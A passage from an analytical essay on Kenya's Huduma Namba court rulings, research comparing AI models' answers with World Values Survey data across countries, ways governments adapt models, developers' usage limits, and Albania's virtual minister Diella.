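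The foreign companies objected that nobody had served them with court papers abroad. Aburili answered that they had agents in Kenya and had been arguing the case through a Nairobi law firm for months before objecting. A company that scans eyes in Nairobi through local agents will therefore find it hard to claim that Kenyan courts have no jurisdiction over it.

Worldcoin and the state had both collected biometrics from large numbers of people without the required assessment. Aburili made the companies destroy the data, while Ngaah let the government keep its database if it completed the assessment. A good argument for the difference is that a state needs to know who its citizens are and a token company doesn't. Worldcoin had also ignored a direct instruction. But the commissioner tried to restrain Worldcoin in 2022, a year after going to court to defend the Huduma Card, which suggests that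 a new regulator finds it easier to confront a foreign firm than the government that appointed her.

### Whose rules stopped the system?

The rule that stopped the Huduma Card came from Europe. Section 31's list of what an assessment must contain matches the list in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) almost word for word. The 2020 judges noted that Kenya's definition of personal data also came from that regulation and from an African Union convention. They used a European advisory body's paper on the risks of biometrics and a European Court of Human Rights ruling on DNA. The campaigners who used the European-derived rule to stop the card had described Huduma Namba as a copy of an Indian system.

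This is arguably another transplant. Foreign organisations helped bring the arguments to Nairobi. Anand Venkatanarayanan, the petitioners' Indian expert, testified that the Open Society Foundation had recruited him, and another witness worked for Privacy International in London. European impact assessments also depend on a regulator strong enough to reject bad ones, and Kenya's regulator had been in office for two days when the government announced the cards. If officials learn to produce the assessments without changing anything, the result will be the kind of mimicry that Pritchett and colleagues described.

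The imported law may also have influenced which complaints could succeed. Campaigners won on DNA, GPS and the missing assessment, which are all about data, but lost on the Nubians' difficulty in getting papers, the issue that had brought the Nubian Rights Forum to court. A data protection law strongly protects the privacy of people in a database but does less for people trying to get into one. This is only part of the explanation, because Kenya's own constitution forbids discrimination and the claim under it failed for lack of proof.

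The case for self-rule begins with that constitution, which Kenyans approved in a 2010 referendum and which explicitly protects privacy. Most of the people who enforced it, including the judges, were Kenyan. The 2020 bench refused to use the EU's GDPR as its standard because it was "a regional negotiated regulation". The judges preferred the privacy principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and noted that the African Union's convention repeats them. They also drew on South African, Indian and American cases, accepting or rejecting their reasoning point by point. Ngaah then based the duty to carry out an assessment on the Kenyan constitution, so the duty no longer depended on the date of the borrowed act.

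This second account fits the record better. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard found that borrowed law works best where people adapt it or already know its principles. Kenyan lawyers did adapt it, and Kenya had already written privacy into its constitution. A rule's origin seems to matter less than whether local people can use it against their own government. By that measure, the European clause served Kenyans better than the locally written software, whose design they were not allowed to see.

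Section 31 could also be applied more broadly than it has been so far. It covers risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which is wide enough to include the risk that an old man without papers will be unable to enrol. An assessment of Maisha Namba could include a count of the people this happens to, without any change to the act.

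## Survey questions put to AI models: whose answers they give

Outsiders learned how Huduma Namba worked mainly by going to court, but anyone with an account can question an AI model, and researchers have done so with the questions pollsters ask people. They mostly use the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples in about 120 countries about subjects such as religion, authority and national pride, in waves several years apart. A researcher gives the model a question with its answer options, records the answer, and compares it with people's answers in each country. If nobody has told the model which country to answer for, the result shows its default answers.

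### Measuring the distance

One survey question asks whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something the respondent doesn't mind. Suppose a model and the people of three countries answer as follows (I have invented the percentages).

| | Good | Don't mind | Bad | Average score | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 35% | 40% | 25% | 1.9 | |
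| Country A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.4 | 35 points |
| Country B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2.0 | 5 points |
| Country C | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.0 | 40 points |

The distance between a country's answers and the model's is half the sum of the gaps between their percentages. For Country A the gaps are 35, 20 and 15 points, so the distance is 35 points. This is the share of people in Country A who would have to change their answer for the country's percentages to match the model's. The model's answers are closest to Country B's.

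Many studies compare average scores instead, counting "good" as 1, "don't mind" as 2 and "bad" as 3. The model then looks equally close to Countries B and C, although people in Country C are bitterly divided and hardly anyone there would answer as the model does. Johnson's doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine* (2026), therefore compares whole distributions of answers. Johnson found that the model's answers on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. An average over many questions would hide a result like this.

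Researchers often compare answers to many questions using a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It reduces ten questions to two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress tolerance, gender equality and taking part in public life. Each country and each model is a point on the map, and researchers measure the straight-line distance between a model and a country. The two scales account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two points can coincide even if the underlying answers differ.

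### Five GPT models

Tao, Viberg and colleagues put the ten questions to OpenAI models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023). The version published in 2024 covered five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They told each model to answer as an average human being, tried ten wordings of that instruction on all but GPT-3, and placed the results on a map of 107 countries and territories.

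All five models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the English questions, the training text or the values of the American developers.

The researchers then told the models which country to answer for. With the three later models, this brought the answers closer to real respondents' answers for 71% to 81% of countries, and GPT-4o's average distance from those answers fell from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, so naming Finland made GPT-4o's answers much less like those of Finns.

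### Newer models, 2026

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four newer models on 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, and averaged ten attempts. Their map uses a different scale from Tao's, and the average country on it is 0.40 units from the centre.

| Model | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named | Lean towards self-expression, country named | Years behind the latest survey |
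|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 4.7 |

When no country was named, all four models did worse than guessing the middle of the map for every country. Naming the country removed most of the error. Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had the largest remaining lean towards self-expression.

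The last column comes from finding which wave of a country's survey each model's answers for that country match most closely. The lag is approximate because the waves are years apart, but telling the models the year of the latest survey did not bring their answers closer to it. In the ten countries whose values had clearly moved in one direction, the models typically reproduced 45% to 68% of the movement. An official who tells a model to answer for her country may therefore get answers that fit the country as it was some years ago better than they fit it now.

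The audit also covers few of the countries where governments have leapfrogged. It includes only countries with at least three surveys, and Kenya is not among the four in Africa that qualify (Egypt, Morocco, Nigeria and Zimbabwe).

### Advice about marriage and work

People ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in questionnaires. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or challenge a manager. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 answers for users from ten countries, in English and in local languages. Two other AI models scored each answer from 1 (put the family or group first) to 5 (put the individual first). Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with each country's answers to related World Values Survey questions.

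The advice was more individualist than the survey answers by 0.76 points on average. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. It was widest on whether a woman should keep her career after marriage. On challenging a manager, the models advised slightly more deference than the surveys would suggest. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more group-minded than people's answers. Jeripity Venkata suspects that the models learned an old stereotype of Japan, which would fit the lag that Daryani and colleagues found.

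The direction of these results is more believable than their size. A country's views on divorce stood in for its views on arranged marriage. Survey answers and advice also don't share a scale, so it is unclear what a gap of zero would mean. The two AI judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58.

Even an accurately measured gap between a model's answers and a country's survey answers would not show that the model's advice was bad. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to give up her job may already disagree with most of her neighbours, and advice that matched the national average could serve her worse.

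### Limits on human rights

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used scenarios closer to the work of a government in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* In each of the 144 scenarios, a government restricts one of 24 rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, either mildly or severely, in normal times, during unrest or after a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios into seven more languages, for a total of 1,152. Eleven models, released in 2025 or earlier, rated each restriction from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

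The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on political and civil ones. The former include social security and an adequate standard of living, the rights most at stake in a ration shop. Most models also endorsed restrictions more in Hindi and Chinese than in English. The most extreme case was GPT-3.5, an older model, which averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. If newer models still do this, an office working in Hindi and one working in English in the same Indian state could get different advice about the same policy.

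The format of the answer mattered too. Samway and colleagues had four people judge 20 of the scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from the people when answering with a number, but nine did when they wrote a paragraph, which another AI model then scored. Most of those nine accepted restrictions more readily than the people had. Four people are too few to represent human opinion, but the comparison suggests that testing a model with tick-boxes may not show what it would write in a memo.

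### Small changes of wording

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether models' answers stay the same when the format of a question changes. They gave five leading models of the time 180 survey questions, then reversed the order of the options or asked for a number instead of words. The questions still meant the same thing, but the answers often changed by more than the typical difference between countries.

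They also ran a hiring test in which an AI model rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. They then asked which letters the five models preferred. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the letters changed their preferences considerably on several cultural traits. Telling the models that they were career coaches instead of hiring managers did the same on some traits.

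In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a widely discussed finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original researchers had made the model choose a side. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of countries when they asked the same way, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time. They concluded that the ranking depended heavily on the format of the question.

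This is a good reason not to call the ranking a belief, but it's less reassuring for a ministry, because many official decisions are forced choices. A claims officer has to pay or refuse, and a model that stays neutral when it can may still lean one way when it has to choose.

### A short questionnaire in English

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated Tao and colleagues' test on twelve models, including four Chinese ones and AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. Every model they could place on the map fell in the self-expression half, including the Chinese ones.

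Nguyen and Ahmad could not place AceGPT among the countries because it refused to answer the question on national pride. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion. These are among the questions that separate countries most sharply, and the ones developers are most likely to train a model to avoid. When Nguyen and Ahmad substituted a neutral value for AceGPT's missing answer, only as an illustration, the model came out near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby.

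If training text were the whole explanation, Chinese and Arabic text should have pulled these models towards China and the Arab world. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore read the Western lean as partly a product of the test, which consists of ten questions in English squeezed into two dimensions. They checked how noisy it is with a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) ÷ variation between models

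The noise was larger than the differences between models in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in Tao and colleagues' study.

The 42% figure mainly undermines claims that one model is more Western than another, and is less damaging to the main finding. The ratio's denominator measures how much the models differ from each other, not how far they are from any country. If all twelve shared the same lean, they would differ little and the ratio would be high, even if each gave steady answers far from Jordan's. Adding the two kinds of noise together also produces more failures than the usual way of combining independent errors.

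Longer tests give steadier comparisons. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave twenty models 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action that express opposite values. Changing the topic or the model's role moved scores by more than a fifth of the scale, but the order of the models stayed much the same, including when eleven of them answered in Russian. Some of that steadiness may come from the test's design. The options always appeared in the same order, and the option that counted towards the score was nearly always the second one wherever a check could identify it, so a model that tends to choose the second option would score high every time. The test also has no human answers to compare with, so it can't show which country a model resembles.

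The English questionnaire doesn't fully explain the individualist lean either. Models' advice also leaned individualist on Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, which had a different format and were given partly in Hindi, Russian and other languages. Using the local language made Claude's advice a little more group-minded and Gemini's a little less. The lean is probably real, but the questionnaire is probably too short to measure its exact size or rank the models reliably.

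Developers' choices may also contribute. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the researcher David Rozado, who found that most chat models give left-leaning answers to political tests, while the same kinds of model are fairly neutral before the final training that turns them into chat models. The text a model first learns from depends partly on who happens to write on the internet, but developers choose the ratings and examples used in the final training. A lean that appears at that stage therefore reflects their choices more directly, even if they did not intend it.

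### Which Indians, which Kenyans?

All of these distances treat a country as one respondent. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey. For each question, they scored how closely a model matched a person:

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ number of options

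On a five-point question, a person who answers 5 and a model that answers 3 get a similarity score of 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Averaged over all the questions, the scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 depending on the model. They were higher for people with more education and income, and lower for religious people. Protestants scored 0.05 more than Muslims, and people who lived comfortably scored 0.04 more than those who struggled most to get by. Sweden, the highest-scoring country, scored 0.09 more than Bulgaria, the lowest.

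Country was the largest single divide, even after the researchers adjusted for the different mix of people in each country. But it explained only 7% to 28% of the variation between individuals, and for most models the fifteen social traits together explained about as much.

The gaps are small, partly because a model that always picks the middle option is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement of the ten models, and it also tended to answer near the middle of the scale. A high score can mean that a model represents people well or that it gives noncommittal answers.

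Nobody has run this comparison on the people who use Indian ration shops or apply for Kenyan identity cards. If the European pattern holds there, models' answers will be least like those of the poorer and more religious people who deal most with welfare offices. Telling a model to answer as an Indian would then help a graduate in Delhi more than Asha, the invented tea picker.

### Why a survey answer is not a decision

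Suppose Asha's fingerprint scan fails and a ministry uses an AI model to advise the shopkeeper on whether to give her the grain. The closest of the map's ten questions to her case is whether most people can be trusted. None covers whether it is worse to feed a cheat or to send a hungry family home, and that judgment decides whether she gets the grain.

Even a questionnaire that asked this directly might not predict the decision. People's answers to values surveys have some connection with their behaviour, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. Didenko and colleagues review several studies that tested this. One found almost no correlation (0.04) between models' answers to a values questionnaire and what the same models wrote about concrete situations. Others found correlations below about 0.3 between models' stated values and how they rate actions or share out donations.

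The surveys are still useful for finding defaults. They show where a model's answers fall when the prompt names no country, and that adding a sentence that names one can change them a lot. But the earlier test for an encoded value requires that a default shift a burden onto someone, and the surveys can't show this because a questionnaire has no claimants.

A ministry could check whether a model treats claimants differently by giving it several thousand invented claims that are identical except for one detail, such as the claimant's religion, the language of the file or a missing birth certificate, and counting the refusals. Among the studies here, Khan and colleagues' study of cover letters comes closest to this test. Their results suggest the ministry should use the exact instructions and answer format its staff will use, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

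## Experiments in adapting AI models, and the limits developers set

A ministry that dislikes a model's defaults can change them in two ways. It can add an instruction to the prompt, such as a sentence telling the model that it serves Kenyans. This costs almost nothing but works only while the instruction stays in the prompt. Or it can retrain the model on local examples, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it behaves differently even without an instruction. Retraining requires either a model whose weights the ministry can download or a developer willing to do the work.

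### Naming the country

Naming a country usually brings a model's answers closer to that country's, but the wording of the instruction matters too. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 settings, each pairing a language with a country, such as Arabic with Jordan or English with Kenya. They tried four prompts in each setting, which gave 21,008 answers.

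They scored the gap between each answer and the real answers of people in that setting, from 0 (identical) to 1. The models' ordinary English answers started with gaps of 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt narrowed the gap, with a negative number where the prompt widened it.

| Model | Local language only | "I am from Kenya" | "Answer as if you are from Kenya" | "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" |
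|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models and cut GPT-5.4's gap by about a fifth. Switching to the local language without naming the country made three of the four models slightly worse, so a ministry that only translates its chatbot has probably not adapted the chatbot's values.

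The wording that worked best asked the model to predict local people's opinions, and of the wordings tested it is the least like a request to a public service. A claimant who writes to a welfare office wants help with her claim. The wording closest to her situation was "I am from Kenya", which changed GPT-5.4's answers but brought them hardly any closer to those of local people.

No instruction could have closed the whole gap, because each model gave one answer per question, while people within a country gave different answers. If 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, a model that answers yes still leaves a gap of 0.4. Part of the remaining gap therefore reflects disagreement among the country's people.

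The gains were largest on religion, and in countries whose answers differ most from those of English-speaking countries, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. The models did worst on trust in institutions, fair elections and corruption. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in institutions than Indians report, and did not predict the high trust that Chinese respondents report. It also overestimated how optimistic Argentines and Colombians are about science. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models have a coarse picture of each country. This amounts to a stereotype, accurate on the well-known differences and unreliable on the rest. An office that handles complaints needs to know whether people expect a fair hearing, and the models were weakest on that kind of question.

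### Retraining on a group's answers

Retraining can do more than an instruction, but it can also change the model's answers for people nobody meant to affect. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* used a method that freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. The researchers had models play 63 types of people from China, Slovakia and the United States and asked them how important God is in their lives, on a scale of 1 to 10. They then picked the five types that each model represented worst, which were all American for Bielik, a Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model.

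The researchers trained each model on how its five groups had answered about 200 other survey questions, none about religion, and then asked about God again. Bielik's error for its five American groups fell by 16.8% on average, while Qwen's rose by 13.9%, although the rise narrowly missed statistical significance. Training on a single graphics chip took less than 14 minutes for Bielik and about five for Qwen.

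The training also raised Bielik's error for Chinese people by about 50%. In the survey, Americans rated God 6.7 out of 10 on average and Chinese respondents 2.8. The training had pushed up Bielik's answers for everyone, including groups whose answers should have gone down. This happened to make it more accurate for Slovaks, who average 6.4. The researchers found no significant harm when they averaged over all the groups they had not targeted, and discovered the damage only when they looked at each country separately. The five groups with the largest errors were all American before the training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

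This was one question put to small models, and a larger model may be better at keeping groups apart. The training data would be a problem for a model of any size, because the researchers trained the models only on each group's most common answer. If 45% of a group chose one option and the rest split between two others, the training data left out the views of the other 55%.

### A Sri Lankan dataset

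Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, tried to retrain models on Sri Lankan values. They surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept the 40 of 51 candidate values that more than half the volunteers endorsed. An AI model then turned about 47,000 Sri Lankan news articles into some 150,000 short scenarios, each illustrating one of the values, which the team machine-translated into Sinhala. To test the results, they wrote 1,000 pairs of statements and asked models which statements were justifiable.

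| Model | Correct before retraining | Correct after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 61% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 65% | 74% |
| Aya-Expanse, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 57% |

The team fully retrained the smallest model but lacked the computing power to do the same for the other two, so it gave them an add-on that required less. The add-on helped one model and harmed another. In Sinhala, the smallest model's score rose from 49% to 80%, and it stopped giving unusable replies, which had made up 18% of its answers.

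But Gemma 4, a larger Google model with no Sri Lankan retraining, scored 95%. Most societies share many of the 40 values, such as determination, health and hospitality, and it made little difference whether the models were told to judge by Sri Lankan or universal standards. The test therefore probably measured how well a model reads Sinhala and follows instructions more than whether it holds distinctively Sri Lankan values. This may be good news for a ministry, since the adaptation its citizens need most could be competence in their language.

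Locally built models do not necessarily predict local opinion better. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested small models made for Arabic, Russian and Hindi, and none predicted local answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini, though their small size could explain this.

### What OpenAI lets a country change

Few governments can train a leading model, so how far they can adapt one depends on its developer's rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which no customer can override, come first, followed by the rules that OpenAI sets for a particular product. Instructions from developers who build on the models come next, then those from users, then guidelines that a model can drop if the context calls for it. A ministry that builds a benefits assistant on OpenAI's models would be a developer, so its instructions would outrank a claimant's.

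OpenAI gives developers a lot of freedom, partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That reasoning doesn't apply to a ministry, because a claimant who dislikes the welfare office's chatbot cannot take her claim to another office.

Some limits apply to every deployment. OpenAI says it will not let its models facilitate severe harms such as genocide, persecution and mass surveillance. It also says it will not let them be used for manipulation, for "targeted or scaled exclusion" or to erode participation in civic life, and it commits to protecting users' privacy. A rule like Jharkhand's, which left hundreds of thousands of people without grain, might count as scaled exclusion, but OpenAI would have to decide that.

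OpenAI makes further promises about its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how they apply to national versions. Localisation may change the language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, the response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added.

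OpenAI was then piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to local curricula and teaching methods, but had no results to report. Estonia is an easy case for this kind of adaptation because it has an elected government and because schools everywhere expect the state to set the curriculum.

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was building a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with the AI group G42. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. One unnamed source's account of a hope is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. Other people in the country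 would still get the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law restricts content.

The partnership has since grown. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had signed a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary to spread its technology through government, business and education. The report did not mention the special version of ChatGPT.

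A chatbot that followed the monarchy's line would not necessarily break OpenAI's rules. The company's promise about the balance of facts applies only to products it offers directly to consumers, as does its pledge in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity on purpose. OpenAI encourages other developers and organisations to follow these consumer rules but does not require it. The ban on manipulation still applies to them. Using a tool to draft officials' speeches in the government's voice would not break that ban, but using it in a classroom might, because pupils could take its account of the monarchy as fact.

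Governments can also use the exception for legal compliance by outlawing discussion of a subject that they may not ask OpenAI to keep out of ChatGPT. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request is illegal. The notice is a safeguard because it lets readers know that something is missing and they can look for it elsewhere, but it could also frighten them out of looking.

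### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic, a rival American developer, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It ranks authority similarly, with Anthropic first, then the operators who build products on Claude, then users. Operators can restrict or loosen Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust whatever the operator leaves open. Governments have no rank of their own, so a ministry that built a service on Claude would be an operator.

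Operators can't override some protections for users. Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It should also refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against them. Because this second protection covers only illegal discrimination, it is weaker where the law itself is discriminatory, as with the vetting that Kenya's Nubians challenged in court.

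Anthropic wants Claude to be something people of many traditions and worldviews would have reason to welcome, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them. This leaves more to the model's judgment than OpenAI's promises about national versions do, which may help in situations nobody foresaw but is harder to check. Anyone can see whether ChatGPT displays a notice, but finding out whether people of many traditions welcome Claude would take something like the survey research described earlier.

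Anthropic also sets absolute limits, including a ban on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power over a society. It trains some specialised models that its constitution does not fully cover, a gap similar to the one around OpenAI's work for governments.

### Who speaks for a country?

The case for letting governments set a model's defaults runs roughly as follows.

1. A model in public use should fit the values of the people it serves.
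2. A country's government speaks for its people's values.
3. So the government should set the model's defaults.

The advice of unadapted models differs so much from what most Nigerians or Indians tell pollsters that fitting models to local values is appealing. But people within a country differ too. In the European comparison described earlier, country explained at most 28% of the variation between individuals. Fitting the majority's values can also be unjust. If most people in a country think that some minority deserves less help, a model that fitted their values would give that minority less. Adapting models to a country is a good aim for language, law and manners, but it is much more dangerous when deciding who deserves what.

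The claim that a government speaks for its people's values is strongest where people elect it. An elected government has a better right than a company in San Francisco to decide how a welfare office treats claimants, and voters can remove it. The claim is weaker for a minority that loses every vote, and weaker still where the state disputes that the minority belongs, as Kenya's Nubians say theirs does. It is also weaker in the UAE, where nobody elected the ruling families and about nine in ten residents are foreigners.

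The Sri Lankan case shows that a minority can be left out even when nobody intends to exclude it. Tamil is an official language there, and the state fought Tamil separatists in a civil war that ended in 2009. Muthugala and colleagues offered their survey in Tamil, but made the training data and the test only in Sinhala and English because a third language would have taken more resources. They acknowledge this and plan to add Tamil. Their rule of keeping any value that more than half of people endorse could also override a minority's views. If a majority community makes up 75% of a country, and 80% of it endorses a statement that only 20% of the minority endorses, overall support is 65% and the statement becomes a national value.

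The choice of whom to ask also matters within a country. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore about their values and how they would handle everyday dilemmas. Leaving out some groups within a country shifted the estimate of that country's values. When AI models simulated the population instead, they understated its variety and reflected some groups more than others. A ministry that saved money by asking a model what its citizens think would get a narrower range of views than its citizens hold.

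Even a government that perfectly represented its people would have a conflict of interest. When a welfare office denies Asha her grain, the state saves money, so a ministry that writes the defaults for the model handling her complaint is setting rules for a dispute to which it is a party. The argument therefore supports government control over some defaults, such as the language of a service and the benefit rules that a parliament has passed, but not over how a model describes the government or whether it tells a claimant that she can appeal.

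### Human rights as a fixed limit

Fixed limits are meant to protect people whose government doesn't represent them. A minority that can't win an election can still rely on a rule that the majority can't change, and courts and constitutions already work this way. Many governments have accepted such limits for themselves. Kenya, India, Sri Lanka and Estonia have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, though the UAE has not. A developer that refuses to help those four governments persecute anyone is holding them to their own promise.

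Critics can reply that these limits are another foreign default. OpenAI wrote its red lines, interprets them and can rewrite them, and Kenyans had no vote on them. The goals listed in the *Model Spec* also include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. Even the Universal Declaration of Human Rights dates from 1948, when most of Africa was under colonial rule.

The critics have a stronger argument about which rights the red lines cover than about where those rights came from. The red lines deal mostly with violence, surveillance, manipulation and privacy. They don't mention food or social security, although the ban on exclusion might cover them. Models in the human rights study described earlier also accepted limits on economic and social rights more readily. A family in Jharkhand that lost its rations could reasonably think that whoever wrote the list was thinking of other people's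 problems.

OpenAI keeps the list short because, it wrote, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society. This limits the company's power over its customers but leaves more power with whoever writes the developer's instructions, which in a public service is the government.

The red lines do meet the earlier test for an encoded value, but most of the burden falls, as it should, on governments that want to spy on or persecute people. However, the people the red lines protect cannot enforce them. Kenyans were able to stop the Huduma Card with a data protection rule of European origin because a Kenyan court could apply it. A claimant who believes that a ministry's chatbot breaks OpenAI's ban on exclusion has no court that can apply that ban. A government could change this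 by writing the same limits into its own law or its contract with the developer.

### Letting citizens decide

Researchers use the term "pluralistic alignment" for attempts to make models serve people who disagree. Taylor Sorensen, a computer scientist, and colleagues described three forms of it in 2024. If a Nigerian woman asked whether to keep her job after marrying, an "Overton" model would set out the range of reasonable views. A "steerable" model would answer from the perspective she chose, such as her church's. A "distributional" model would give each answer as often as Nigerians do, so if 60% of them thought she should stay at home, it would say so 60% of the time.

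The distributional form suits a model that predicts surveys, but it would be an odd choice for giving advice, since two people with the same question could get opposite answers by chance. It would be worse in a benefits office, where it would pay some claims and refuse identical ones. The Overton form, which presents every reasonable view, works well for advice but can't settle a claim, because an officer still has to decide whether to pay it.

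Asking people about particular situations should be more informative than asking about their values in general. Yao and colleagues found that answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted people's priorities in concrete dilemmas, and that these priorities could reverse from one topic to another. But participants answered only questions they had rated as culturally distinctive, so the results probably exaggerate how much the four countries differ in daily life.

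Citizens can also write the rules directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. According to the review of earlier work in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, the model showed less bias across nine social dimensions, and its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The organisers favoured principles that had support from each main opinion group. In the invented country above, this rule would have blocked the statement with 65% support, because the minority rejected it.

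Those principles came from Americans, so a Kenyan ministry that adopted them would be importing another set of defaults. It could instead import the procedure and ask Kenyans the questions, including enough Nubians and herders to count their votes separately. But people are likely to agree on general principles and disagree on cases. "Treat everyone fairly" would win a vote in almost any country, but a shopkeeper couldn't learn from it what to do when Asha's fingerprint fails. To settle that, citizens would have to vote on the fallback itself, knowing how many families each option would turn away and how much grain it would lose.

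## Imported AI in public services: early reports and the comparison with ID systems

Governments have begun putting foreign AI models into public services without first asking citizens what the fallback should be if the systems fail. There is far more evidence about their plans than about the results. Albania has appointed an AI system as a minister, Rwanda has signed an agreement with Anthropic, and a chain of Kenyan clinics has compared clinicians with and without an AI adviser.

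### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, an avatar of a woman in traditional dress. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot helping people find services on the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) created it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*.

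Diella is not legally a minister. The president's decree appointing the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, which DW pointed out gave him control over something with no legal existence. This at least gives people a human to blame if the software goes wrong, but he also heads the government whose tenders Diella is supposed to clean up. Semini (2025) reports in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* that opposition members banged on their desks during the avatar's address and said the government would use it to hide corruption, though they did not explain how.

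Five months later, Diella was still a chatbot. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) quotes an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become a system that makes decisions by itself. Diella had, however, won an award for government innovation in Dubai.

At a 2026 press conference published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that local experts had written 450 pages of specifications for a new procurement system and that the World Bank had raised no objection to them. Under the plan, Diella would collect companies' documents from more than 40 public registers, so that officials could no longer tamper with the paperwork. It would also help write specifications, estimate prices and evaluate bids.

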